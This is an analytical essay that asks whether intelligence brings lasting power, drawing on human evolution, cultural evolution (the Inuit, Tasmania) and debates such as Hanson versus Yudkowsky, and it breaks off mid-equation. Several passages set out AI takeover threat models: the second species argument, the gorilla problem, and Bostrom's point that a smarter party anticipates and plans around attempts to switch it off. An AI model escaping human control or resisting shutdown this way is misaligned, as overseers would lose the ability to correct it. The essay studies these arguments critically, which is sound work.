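# Intelligence and lasting power: the evidence from evolution, groups, firms and nations

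## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

The claim that intelligence brings lasting power means, in its plainest form, that when two parties differ in intelligence, the more intelligent one ends up in control and stays there. The parties may be species, people, firms, nations or machines. The claim matters most in arguments about the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares humanity's prospects beside a far more intelligent machine to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a version about rival states, which it calls the dominance doctrine. In this version, whoever first builds an AI system well beyond human ability gains overwhelming military and economic superiority and can then keep it.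 People who make the claim usually support it with examples from the past, above all the human position among animals.

The claim makes three assertions. The first is that intelligence causes power, rather than merely occurring alongside it. The second is that this power is large enough to outweigh other advantages, such as numbers, wealth or weapons. The third is that the power lasts. Any of these can be false while the others are true. If a high test score adds a few per cent to a person's salary, intelligence causes power, but only a little. If an invention wins a war but every rival army has copied it ten years later, the power was large but brief. A landowning family that keeps its estates for five centuries has lasting power, but intelligence may have had nothing to do with it.

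### Measuring intelligence apart from success

In ordinary use, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve new problems. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) instead defines it as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that has been influential. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) presents this alongside a similar definition from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which ties intelligence to how likely an agent's actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived.

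Defining intelligence this way can make the claim true by definition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining it in roughly these terms and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence means power, "the more intelligent party tends to prevail" means only that the party that tends to prevail tends to prevail, and no observation could count against it.

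The full mathematical version of the definition, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out, avoids the circle at a price. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so that simple environments weigh more. A fortune or an army belongs to one particular environment. The agent does not carry it into the others, so it adds almost nothing to the total. But nobody can compute K exactly, and history supplies only one environment per agent. Stalin's career shows how one man fared in one country from one starting position, which is very little to go on for an average over all possible settings. The circle closes when someone reads intelligence off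 a single success.

Psychologists' tests avoid this problem because their scores don't depend on a person's later career. Alfred Binet's test of 1905 gave children thirty short tasks, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits, and rated each child against others of the same age. John Raven's later test asks people to pick the shape that continues a pattern, which requires very little prior knowledge. Legg and Hutter report that scores on standard tests stay stable over a person's life and predict school performance well. Psychologists use that prediction to check that the tests work, so the measure isn't fully independent of success. But school marks are very different from control over other people. Test scores could turn out not to predict power at all, and a fair test of the claim requires that possibility.

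Measures of intelligence are much weaker outside our own species. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, with the average fixed at 100, and gives no scale on which to place a crow. Experimenters also design animal tests around human senses, although rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell. And there is no obvious outcome against which to check an animal's score. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Biologists who compare species therefore often fall back on relative brain size, meaning brain size compared with what one would expect for an animal of that body size. This is a proxy for intelligence, but it can be measured without knowing which species flourished.

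Intelligence must also mean the same thing at every step of an argument. Müller and Cannon argue that it doesn't in the standard argument for AI catastrophe. In their reading, the premise that a superintelligent machine would escape human control concerns general intelligence of the human sort, which includes reflecting on one's goals. They read the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal as concerning only skill at finding means to a given end. Häggström (2021) replied that the argument still holds. Whoever is right about machines, the historical argument could also shift between meanings. Humans may owe their success to everything human minds do, including talking, teaching and keeping promises, and it would be a mistake to credit it all to problem-solving.

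### Power to and power over

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, including against the resistance of others. This definition joins two ideas that theorists often separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of getting some future good. Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will within a social relationship despite resistance. Philosophers call Hobbes's idea "power to" and Weber's "power over". Some treat power over others as one kind of ability, and others think the word has two meanings.

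The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows why the difference between power to do things and power over others matters. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses power. But one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the patients can also do more than before. So the argument "machines will gain power, one side's power is another's loss, therefore humans will lose power" is invalid, because "power" means power to do things at the start and power over others at the end. Likewise, historical evidence that clever people invent more, or that skilled nations grow richer, shows a gain in power to do things but doesn't by itself show that they came to control anyone.

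Bales describes several ways of making that step. A party that wants land or minerals may take them from others. It may use its new means to force others to work, or to stop them interfering. Or it may change the world so much in pursuing its own ends that others can no longer live as they did. None of these is inevitable, because even the winner of a war loses lives and resources, and a stronger nation sometimes does better by trading with a weaker one than by conquering it.

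Dominance is a position in which one party's aims usually prevail when they conflict with another's. The term applies whether or not the position is fair, unlike Bales's "domination", which covers only illegitimate power over others. Because dominance requires a conflict, two species that want nothing from each other don't have this relation, however unequal their brains. A dominant party usually has help. *The Grammar of Social Power* analyses social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some people and despite the resistance of others. On that analysis, a general who wins a campaign has soldiers who obey, and the victory is poor evidence of the general's intelligence until we know why they obey.

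### Strategic advantage and how long it lasts

A strategic advantage is a lead in some capability that lets its holder gain at rivals' expense. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Most leads fall far short of that, but some are still dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) adds the major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more but gives no prospect of ruling the world. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

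The usual historical candidate is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant suggested that the United States could have used its few bombs to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing some cities would hardly have defeated it. There is no way to test which of them was right.

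The United States did not try to dominate, which raises the question of whether an unused advantage can be decisive. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that an advantage its holder would never use should not count, and notes that American proposals for a preventive war got no further than a planning exercise. The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, separates the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so. Sytsma's approach seems better for reading history. A state that could have dominated but held back leaves no conquest in the record, so a definition that requires use would group it with states that were never able to dominate.

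Persistence is how long an advantage lasts before rivals match it or it decays. The main force against it is diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice from its first users to others. Sytsma models two competing economies and finds two broad outcomes. In one, diffusion and slow investment erode the leader's head start. In the other, the lead funds further investment, wider use of the technology yields experience that improves it, and the gap grows until the follower can no longer close it. Because these are simulations of future AI under wide ranges of assumed values, they show that both outcomes are possible but not which one past technologies followed.

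Even a long-lasting lead may not show that intelligence brings power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the research group AI Impacts distinguishes two theories using an imaginary Charlotte and David. On the first, if Charlotte has more control than David today, she will have an even greater share tomorrow. On the second, if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she will have more control tomorrow even if he starts with more of everything else. A dynasty that rules for centuries supports only the first theory. Evidence for the second must come from cases in which the more intelligent side began with less.

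### Why the level matters

Whether intelligence leads to lasting power may differ for individuals, groups, firms, nations and species. In two imaginary villages, the fields flood unless the households maintain a shared dyke. Each household has an ability score from 0 to 10. Because everyone's fields depend on the whole dyke, the average harvest per household, in sacks of grain, is ten times the village's average score. The villagers share the grain almost equally, but a household gets one sack more than the average share for each point it scores above the village average, and one sack fewer for each point below.

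The average ability score is 4 in the upper village and 8 in the lower one. A household that scores 6 takes home 42 sacks in the upper village and 78 in the lower. Within either village, a neighbour who scores two points higher gets only two more sacks. Someone who studied a single village would conclude that ability hardly matters, even though comparing the two villages would suggest that it matters enormously. Studying individuals can also overstate how much ability benefits the group. If the ability is skill at haggling over a fixed harvest, the best haggler gets a larger share but the village as a whole gains nothing.

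Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, thinks real societies resemble the first case because people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, while nations with higher average IQs do much better. His example is Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, who died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

Each level also needs its own measures.

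| Level | Stand-in for intelligence | Stand-in for power |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Test scores | Income, high office |
| Group | Collective intelligence: performance as a unit across many kinds of task | Success at a further task |
| Firm | Skills of staff, quality of management | Productivity, profit, market share |
| Nation | Average test scores, inventions | Income, territory, military strength |
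| Species | Relative brain size | Survival, spread into new places |

Some of these are looser measures of intelligence than others. Good management, for example, may reflect money to hire consultants as much as anyone's ability to reason. Several of the outcomes, such as productivity or survival, are power to do things rather than power over others.

### Three standing difficulties

The most famous evidence is a single case, because only one human species is alive today. Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, but also in language, hands, teaching and the scale on which they cooperate, and one case cannot show which of these differences gave humans their power. Extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals add a little evidence, but they shared so much with modern humans that they hardly count as independent cases.

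Survivors are also over-represented in the record. A participant in Grace's discussion argued that since both Cortés and Pizarro overthrew American empires with a few hundred men, the result was no fluke. Whether that follows depends on how many others tried. If forty such expeditions set out, each with a one-in-twenty chance of success, luck alone would produce two conquests on average. The forty is invented, and judging the argument requires the real number, but failed expeditions, bankrupt firms and extinct species leave less evidence than successful ones.

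Causation could also run in reverse. Wealthy families and countries can buy more schooling, better food and better medicine, all of which can raise test scores. A strong link between a nation's skills and its wealth is therefore to be expected whether skill produced wealth or wealth produced skill. Telling the two apart requires a measure of skill from before the wealth arrived, or a change in skill that wealth did not cause.

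### The three positions

There are three competing explanations for lasting power. The first is the intelligence of individual minds. This explanation underlies the "second species" argument, which holds that a more intelligent kind of being would dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. The second is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people build up over generations and that no one person could invent alone. The third is resources and social standing: money, allies, authority and the willingness of others to cooperate.

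## The case that intelligence made humans dominant

The case for the first explanation starts from how poorly equipped the human body is. "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains," according to the description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which attributes our species' dominant position to those brains. Oxford University Press Canada's summary of the book says that human brains made people powerful by producing complex social organisation and technology, including knives sharper than any claw and bulldozers stronger than any muscle. Bostrom's version therefore includes tools and cooperation among the causes of human dominance, but traces both back to the brain.

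The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the same history as a story in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. For ages, predators and prey evolved against each other. Some species grew shells and others grew jaws to crack them, some became poisonous and others came to tolerate the poison, and none won everywhere. Then came humans, soft creatures with no armour, claws or venom. A sensible observer would have said they could never work steel, because their bodies could not produce the heat to melt metal, or alter DNA, because their fingers were too big. The observer would also have said they would need at least ten million years to fly between continents, because evolution works that slowly. All of these forecasts would have been wrong, because the observer was judging humans by their bodies and by the pace of evolution.

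The story is a good answer to someone who dismisses intelligence because they can't see how thinking could turn into physical force. It is weaker as evidence about causes, because it skips most of what happened between soft creatures on the savanna and footprints on the Moon, and those intervening events may explain part of human dominance.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the theme in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page in its online supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, points out that in thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever it is about human brains that explains such differences. They don't think anyone needs a precise definition first, just as no one needs to understand combustion to be burned by a forest fire.

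### The second species argument

The second species argument uses this history to predict what more intelligent machines would do to us. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) sets it out in steps, which come to four premises:

1. When humans and other animals are in conflict, over land for example, human wishes tend to prevail.
2. This is because humans have greater cognitive abilities.
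3. If another "species" appears with greater cognitive abilities than ours, the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made it worthwhile will be lost.
4. AI will become that species.

Premise 1 is a historical observation that few people dispute, at least for large land animals, and premise 2 is a claim about its cause. Premises 3 and 4 extend the argument to machines. Premise 3 turns the explanation of one case into a general rule. It also adds a value judgement, since losing control would be a disaster only if the new species wanted the wrong things. Premise 4 is a forecast about technology.

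AI Impacts lists several objections to the historical half of the argument. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. This example is weaker than it looks, because dominance requires a conflict, and elephants and moths rarely want the same thing. Another objection is that calculators do arithmetic better than any human but don't dominate anyone, so anyone making the argument has to specify which cognitive abilities matter.

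The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom AI Impacts quotes, is more specific. In his 2020 version of the argument, AIs will eventually surpass humans at the kinds of task humans use to maintain and exert control, and if they don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful species. This version is harder to fault, but the history of animals no longer gives it much support. A party that is better at everything control requires, and doesn't want to obey, can obviously take control, but it is uncertain whether AI will be such a party. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 version depends on history even less, because it assumes that the second species would be more powerful than humans. Carlsmith calls the argument far from airtight and values it as an aid to intuition: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

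Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. The name refers to gorillas, who now depend on what humans decide. In a 2015 passage, Bostrom suggests why such dominance would be hard to reverse. He argues that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, but humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. Chimpanzees are a poor test of this explanation, though, because they never understood what was happening and never mounted a planned resistance for humans to foresee.

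Early humans were not rich or numerous, and lions were far stronger, so an existing advantage can't explain how humans came out ahead, as it might in many other examples of lasting power. The machine case differs because the less intelligent party, humans, starts with nearly everything. Humans design and train the machines and own the factories that make them, whereas gorillas had no such control over humans. Bostrom says our one advantage is that we get to make the first move, but the history of apes doesn't show how much that helps. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the comparison compelling but objects to relying on a sample of one, and looks for other animals that could test it.

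### Charisma, guns and money

In the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that human brains produced charisma, guns and money. He is answering the common objection that success takes more than intelligence, since politicians and pop stars get ahead on charm, a clever person is no match for a gun, and an AI would have no money. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another page of the 2025 book's supplement, grants that nerds don't run the world, but Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice. That includes an orator's hold over a crowd and a soldier's aim as well as skill at chess.

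Counting charm and cunning as intelligence is a good answer to the usual objection that chess champions rarely govern countries. But then evidence about chess champions, or about people with high test scores, can't support the claim about species either. There is also a risk of stretching the word "intelligence" until it means power, as Patel did. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake as long as they tie intelligence to brains, so that a lion's claws don't count. They come closer to making it when they say they apply the word to capabilities rather than to any particular process inside the head.

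The reply also works better for charisma than for guns and money. A person's charm comes from their own brain. A rifle is the product of work by thousands of people, most of them dead, and it fires just as well for a dull owner as for a brilliant one. Money depends on other people's beliefs. Yudkowsky himself remarks that it exists for humans because we keep believing in it, and that bees won't sell honey for an electronic payment. Guns and money require human brains, which explains why mice have neither, but it doesn't follow that when both sides are human, the smarter side ends up with the guns.

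### The brain's energy budget

A stronger argument would show that extra intelligence kept giving human ancestors an advantage as they acquired more of it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tries to show this from the growth of our ancestors' brains. The paper is mainly about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, and human evolution is part of its evidence.

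The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could instead go elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. In a species close to evolutionary equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about the same amount to an organism's fitness (its success at passing on its genes) wherever the body uses it. If it added more in the immune system than in the brain, animals with slightly smaller brains would leave more offspring, and brains would shrink until the difference disappeared.

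Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it can do the same thinking on 19 per cent of the body's energy. The brain might then shrink, doing the same work as before and leaving more energy for everything else. Yudkowsky compares this to a household that already has all the light it wants and spends less when it buys efficient bulbs. An animal that can already outwit every deer it hunts would be in that position. Alternatively, the brain might grow, because each unit of brain now accomplishes more and is worth more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that their total spending rises.

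Human brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers from this that during human evolution, more brain tissue produced significantly more thinking, and more thinking produced significantly more fitness. If either effect had weakened sharply, better wiring would have led to smaller brains.

A simple model shows how sharp the fall would have to be. Let b be the energy that goes to the brain and e the amount of thinking it gets from each unit, so that total thinking is T = e·b. Thinking earns fitness F(T), and each unit of energy spent elsewhere in the body earns a fixed amount λ. The best size for the brain is the one at which

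e · F′(e·b) = λ

where F′ is the fitness earned by one more unit of thinking. Better wiring raises e, which makes brain tissue more valuable. But it also raises T, and with diminishing returns that makes each further thought less valuable. The brain grows if a 1 per cent increase in thinking lowers the value of the next thought by less than 1 per cent. In the examples below, the brain starts out using 10 units of energy and its wiring then becomes twice as efficient.

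| How fitness depends on thinking | Brain's energy afterwards | Total thinking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of T | 20 units | 4 times as much |
| Rises with the logarithm of T | 10 units | 2 times as much |
| Approaches a ceiling (a maximum minus a multiple of 1/T) | about 7 units | about 1.4 times as much |

Returns diminish in all three rows. With the square root, an animal must think four times as much to get twice the benefit, but its brain still doubles. So the growth of the human brain is evidence against steeply diminishing returns but is compatible with milder ones. The model also holds λ constant. If human ancestors found richer food, so that spare energy was worth less to the rest of the body, their brains could have grown without better wiring.

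Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument rests on little measurement. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains are wired rather than in brain size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce humans, they would probably have evolved much sooner. Among living people, brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition could affect both. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Difficult births put some limit on the size of a baby's head, but the limit doesn't seem to be strict, because some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. He concludes from this that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent evolution, and he finds it plausible that the returns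 to brain size have levelled off.

Fitness also differs from power. Yudkowsky mentions the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many people considered the most intelligent person of his time, and who had only one child. This difference matters even more for the species as a whole, because natural selection compares an animal mainly with others of its own kind. If a better brain was mainly useful for outwitting the neighbours in contests for food and mates, brains would grow generation after generation, but the species might gain no advantage over lions. Yudkowsky says that competition between humans is much more likely to depend on brains than competition between scorpions is, which suggests that some of the growth did come from this kind of rivalry.

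### Whether the returns diminished

Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claim that the evolution of human intelligence shows no signs of diminishing returns, meaning that successive improvements did not take evolution longer and longer to produce. In his example, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, and about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become ten times harder to find, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. This claim is about how hard intelligence was to produce, not how much power it then brought.

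He anticipates the objection that the two intervals run between fossils that happen to have names, and need not represent equal gains in intelligence. He answers that brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which matters for speech, all seem to have changed at a steady or slightly accelerating pace. But nobody can test the intelligence of extinct species directly. Brain size measures only the amount of tissue, and tools partly reflect what a group had already learned. Without a scale for intelligence, we can't tell whether the step from one kind of stone tool to the next was larger or smaller than the step before.

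Yudkowsky's next piece of evidence is that only one species came to dominate by thinking. He argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have caught up. While human ancestors were slowly developing full grammar out of a simple "protolanguage", chimpanzees should have started on a protolanguage of their own. He contrasts this with poison, which millions of species use and no single species monopolises. But chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection had been pushing them in the same direction, and it may not have been. Humans also had close competitors in the Neanderthals, who made tools and had large brains. The lack of near rivals today may therefore reflect why the Neanderthals died out more than how hard it is to evolve a better brain.

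A subtler objection is that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger in the human line. Each improvement would then have required stronger selection than the last, and the steady pace would hide this. Yudkowsky answers with two results from population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N individuals this takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance drops to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to almost 9,000 generations. If the benefits of better brains had dwindled to almost nothing, brains would have almost stopped improving.

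This is the best part of Yudkowsky's argument, but it establishes only a minimum. If the typical advantage fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, far fewer mutations would succeed, but each one that did would take about 2,600 generations to spread, or roughly 65,000 years at 25 years per generation. Human evolution had millions of years, so returns could have dropped tenfold without stopping it. Yudkowsky also allows that small improvements in thinking would have brought large gains in fitness if people strongly preferred the most intelligent mates, because someone only slightly more intelligent than their rivals could then have had many more children. He considers it far-fetched to explain the whole record this way.

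In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues that diminishing returns are very likely if a brain simply keeps adding cells, partly because of the energy the cells consume. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim of "no diminishing returns", since he thinks the wiring was improving as brains grew, but it means his claim can't be about size alone.

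### Hanson's answer

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that humans outcompeted every other species but disagrees with Yudkowsky about why. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their arguments from a blog in 2008 and an in-person debate in 2011. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have almost all the same brain areas as humans, and that the five million years since the two lines separated were too short for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees take no part in science or the economy. He concludes that a small improvement in a mind's basic design can give its owner abilities that others cannot match.

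Hanson thinks a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the huge stock of particular facts, routines and strategies it holds. He compares a mind to New York, whose value lies in the many people already there doing many particular things. A new city in the desert would attract few people even if it had a better street plan. In his view, the key human advantage was the ability to build up such content through culture, and "no big architectural advantages are needed to explain human domination."

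Hanson also offers an explanation for why the human lead lasted. Useful genes can't pass from one species to another, and chimpanzees could neither copy what humans had nor trade with them. By contrast, he estimates that about half of farming's spread came from neighbours who copied the first farmers and intermarried with them. On this account, a lead lasts when rivals can't copy it, and the size of the mental gap matters much less. Yudkowsky has an answer to this in a blog post written as an imaginary dialogue at the dawn of humanity, in which one speaker says that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution could ever be worth. If so, the barrier to copying was itself partly a difference in intelligence. That seems right for chimpanzees, but it can't be assumed for rivals who are able to learn.

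Hanson also points out that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, but did not immediately make it larger. He takes this as a sign that the change mainly helped people spread innovations. It could equally mean that people were inventing more, so it doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most directly about why chimpanzees can't be scientists. Hanson blamed temperament. He argued that people have domesticated very few animals, and that a chimpanzee who does a job well for a few hours may one day go wild and smash everything. Yudkowsky asked whether a tame chimpanzee would make a good scientist. He mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but who never came close to doing science. Hanson replied that plenty of laboratory work doesn't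 take much intelligence.

Yudkowsky is more convincing here. Disobedience might explain why no chimpanzee works in a warehouse, but not why none has learned algebra. Hanson's stronger reply, in a summary he wrote after the 2011 debate, is that people with low IQs can't do advanced science either, and there is no reason to think their brains lack some special structure. This is a fair point against the idea that humans owe everything to one brilliant design change. But Hanson is then accepting that ordinary differences in intelligence determine who can do science, which is most of what has to be true for the first explanation to hold at that step.

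Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether a further improvement in brains would bring a further rise in power. Hanson proposed a thought experiment in which some humans are given better brain architecture and put in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He expects the rest of humanity would outcompete them because of everything it has built up since language began. Yudkowsky expects a more intelligent machine to avoid that handicap because it could read most of what humanity knows on the internet.

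## The case that shared knowledge made humans dominant

Researchers who study cultural evolution have given the fullest defence of Hanson's view that humans came to dominate through culture rather than better-built brains. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this explains how people came to live almost everywhere on land. Modern humans left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago and reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. In each new region, people needed clothes, tools and local knowledge that nobody could have worked out in one lifetime. They managed through cumulative culture, copying what earlier generations had found and adding a little.

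Katja Grace of AI Impacts illustrates the idea by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice a whole day's effort, whereas Bob can order drinks made on other continents. He also has banks, instant messaging and a vast number of strangers to cooperate with. Much of his power came from the intelligence of other people. Grace writes that individual human intelligence without a society achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

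The comparison makes it hard to deny that a large difference in knowledge can outweigh a difference in intelligence between two people. But because Alice and Bob are both human, it can't show whether chimpanzees, given as many generations, would have built up any knowledge for later chimpanzees to inherit.

### Toddlers and apes

Small children do better than chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones, which suggests that humans are not simply more intelligent all round. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution and working out what someone was trying to do. The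 children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right, while the chimpanzees and orangutans each got only about a third right.

We would expect this pattern if humans start with a special talent for learning from others and acquire much of their other abilities through it. But the testers were human, which may have helped the children most on the social tasks. Children of two and a half are also years away from reasoning as well as adults, so a tie at that age doesn't show that adults owe their later lead entirely to teaching.

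Children also copy more faithfully than chimpanzees do. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones and so open the box more efficiently.

Outside the laboratory, copying everything can be safer. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long soaking and toasting. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A cook who trusted her own judgement would shorten the process and slowly poison her family without noticing anything wrong.

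### Explorers who starved

In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

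The local Inuit, the Netsilik, survived winters of −25 to −35 °C with a great deal of specialised knowledge. They sewed layered clothing from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They built snow houses with entrance tunnels that kept the heat in. To catch a seal, a hunter covered its breathing hole with snow, tethered a bit of down over the remaining gap and waited, sometimes for hours, for the down to move. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him. He and his crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

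Boyd and colleagues treat such episodes as natural experiments. Franklin's men had the same innate intelligence as the Netsilik and two years to use it, so intelligence alone was clearly not enough. The comparison is imperfect, since lead from tinned food may have weakened the crew, and 129 men needed far more game than a small Netsilik camp did. Intelligence does matter, since no chimpanzee could have learned in a lifetime what Amundsen learned in two winters. But the comparison can't show how much it matters, because Franklin's men and the Netsilik did not differ in intelligence.

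The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better-controlled case, because the same people lived in the same place with and without the knowledge to make certain tools. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew the group's crafts, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't make them. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced them. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers, which had been falling, began to rise. The case also bears on how long such power lasts, because one epidemic left the group without its best tools for forty years.

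### Improvement without understanding

An experiment suggests that people can improve a technology without understanding it better, so the kayak and the bow may not have depended on the insights of clever individuals. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, asked volunteers to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each person had five tries, and the next person in the chain saw the last two designs and their speeds. Over chains of five people the wheels became faster, but people at the end of a chain were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would win. In a second version, volunteers could also pass on a written theory. Understanding still did not improve overall, because the theories were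 often incomplete and led the next person to explore fewer designs.

The wheel was easy to improve without understanding it, because it had only four weights to move and participants received an exact speed after each try. A hunter judging a new harpoon has much less information. The experiment shows that a technology can improve faster than its makers' understanding of it, but not that understanding is useless.

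Boyd and colleagues give a historical example with a similar mixture of luck and deliberate problem-solving. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that their kayaks veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which failed, and then fixed a board to the stern like a European rudder, which worked poorly. Younger men imitated him but hid their crude copies below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to keep the kayak steady, and fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel. The crucial step was accidental, but it wouldn't have happened if Reimer hadn't been trying to solve the problem.

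### A model of how skills are lost

If knowledge is shared across a population, the size of the population should matter. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses this idea to explain Tasmania's history. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a strait that eventually became 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

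In the model, N people practise a skill such as making nets, and every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Write z̄ for the average skill and z_h for the skill of the best practitioner. The change in average skill over a generation is then

Δz̄ = (z_h − z̄) + average copying error

This is a special case of the Price equation, a general accounting rule for any evolving population. The bracketed term is the benefit of learning from the best person rather than an average one.

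Most learners end up less skilled than their teacher. Henrich draws each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak lies α below the teacher's skill, and α is larger for skills that are harder to copy. The curve's spread, β, is larger when learners' attempts differ more, so that a few surpass the teacher through luck or experiment. The mean of a Gumbel curve lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average copying error is −α + 0.577β.

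The bracket depends on N. If the present generation's skills follow the same kind of curve with its peak at a, the chance that one person's skill is below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β))

The chance that all N people are below x is this expression raised to the power N, which equals

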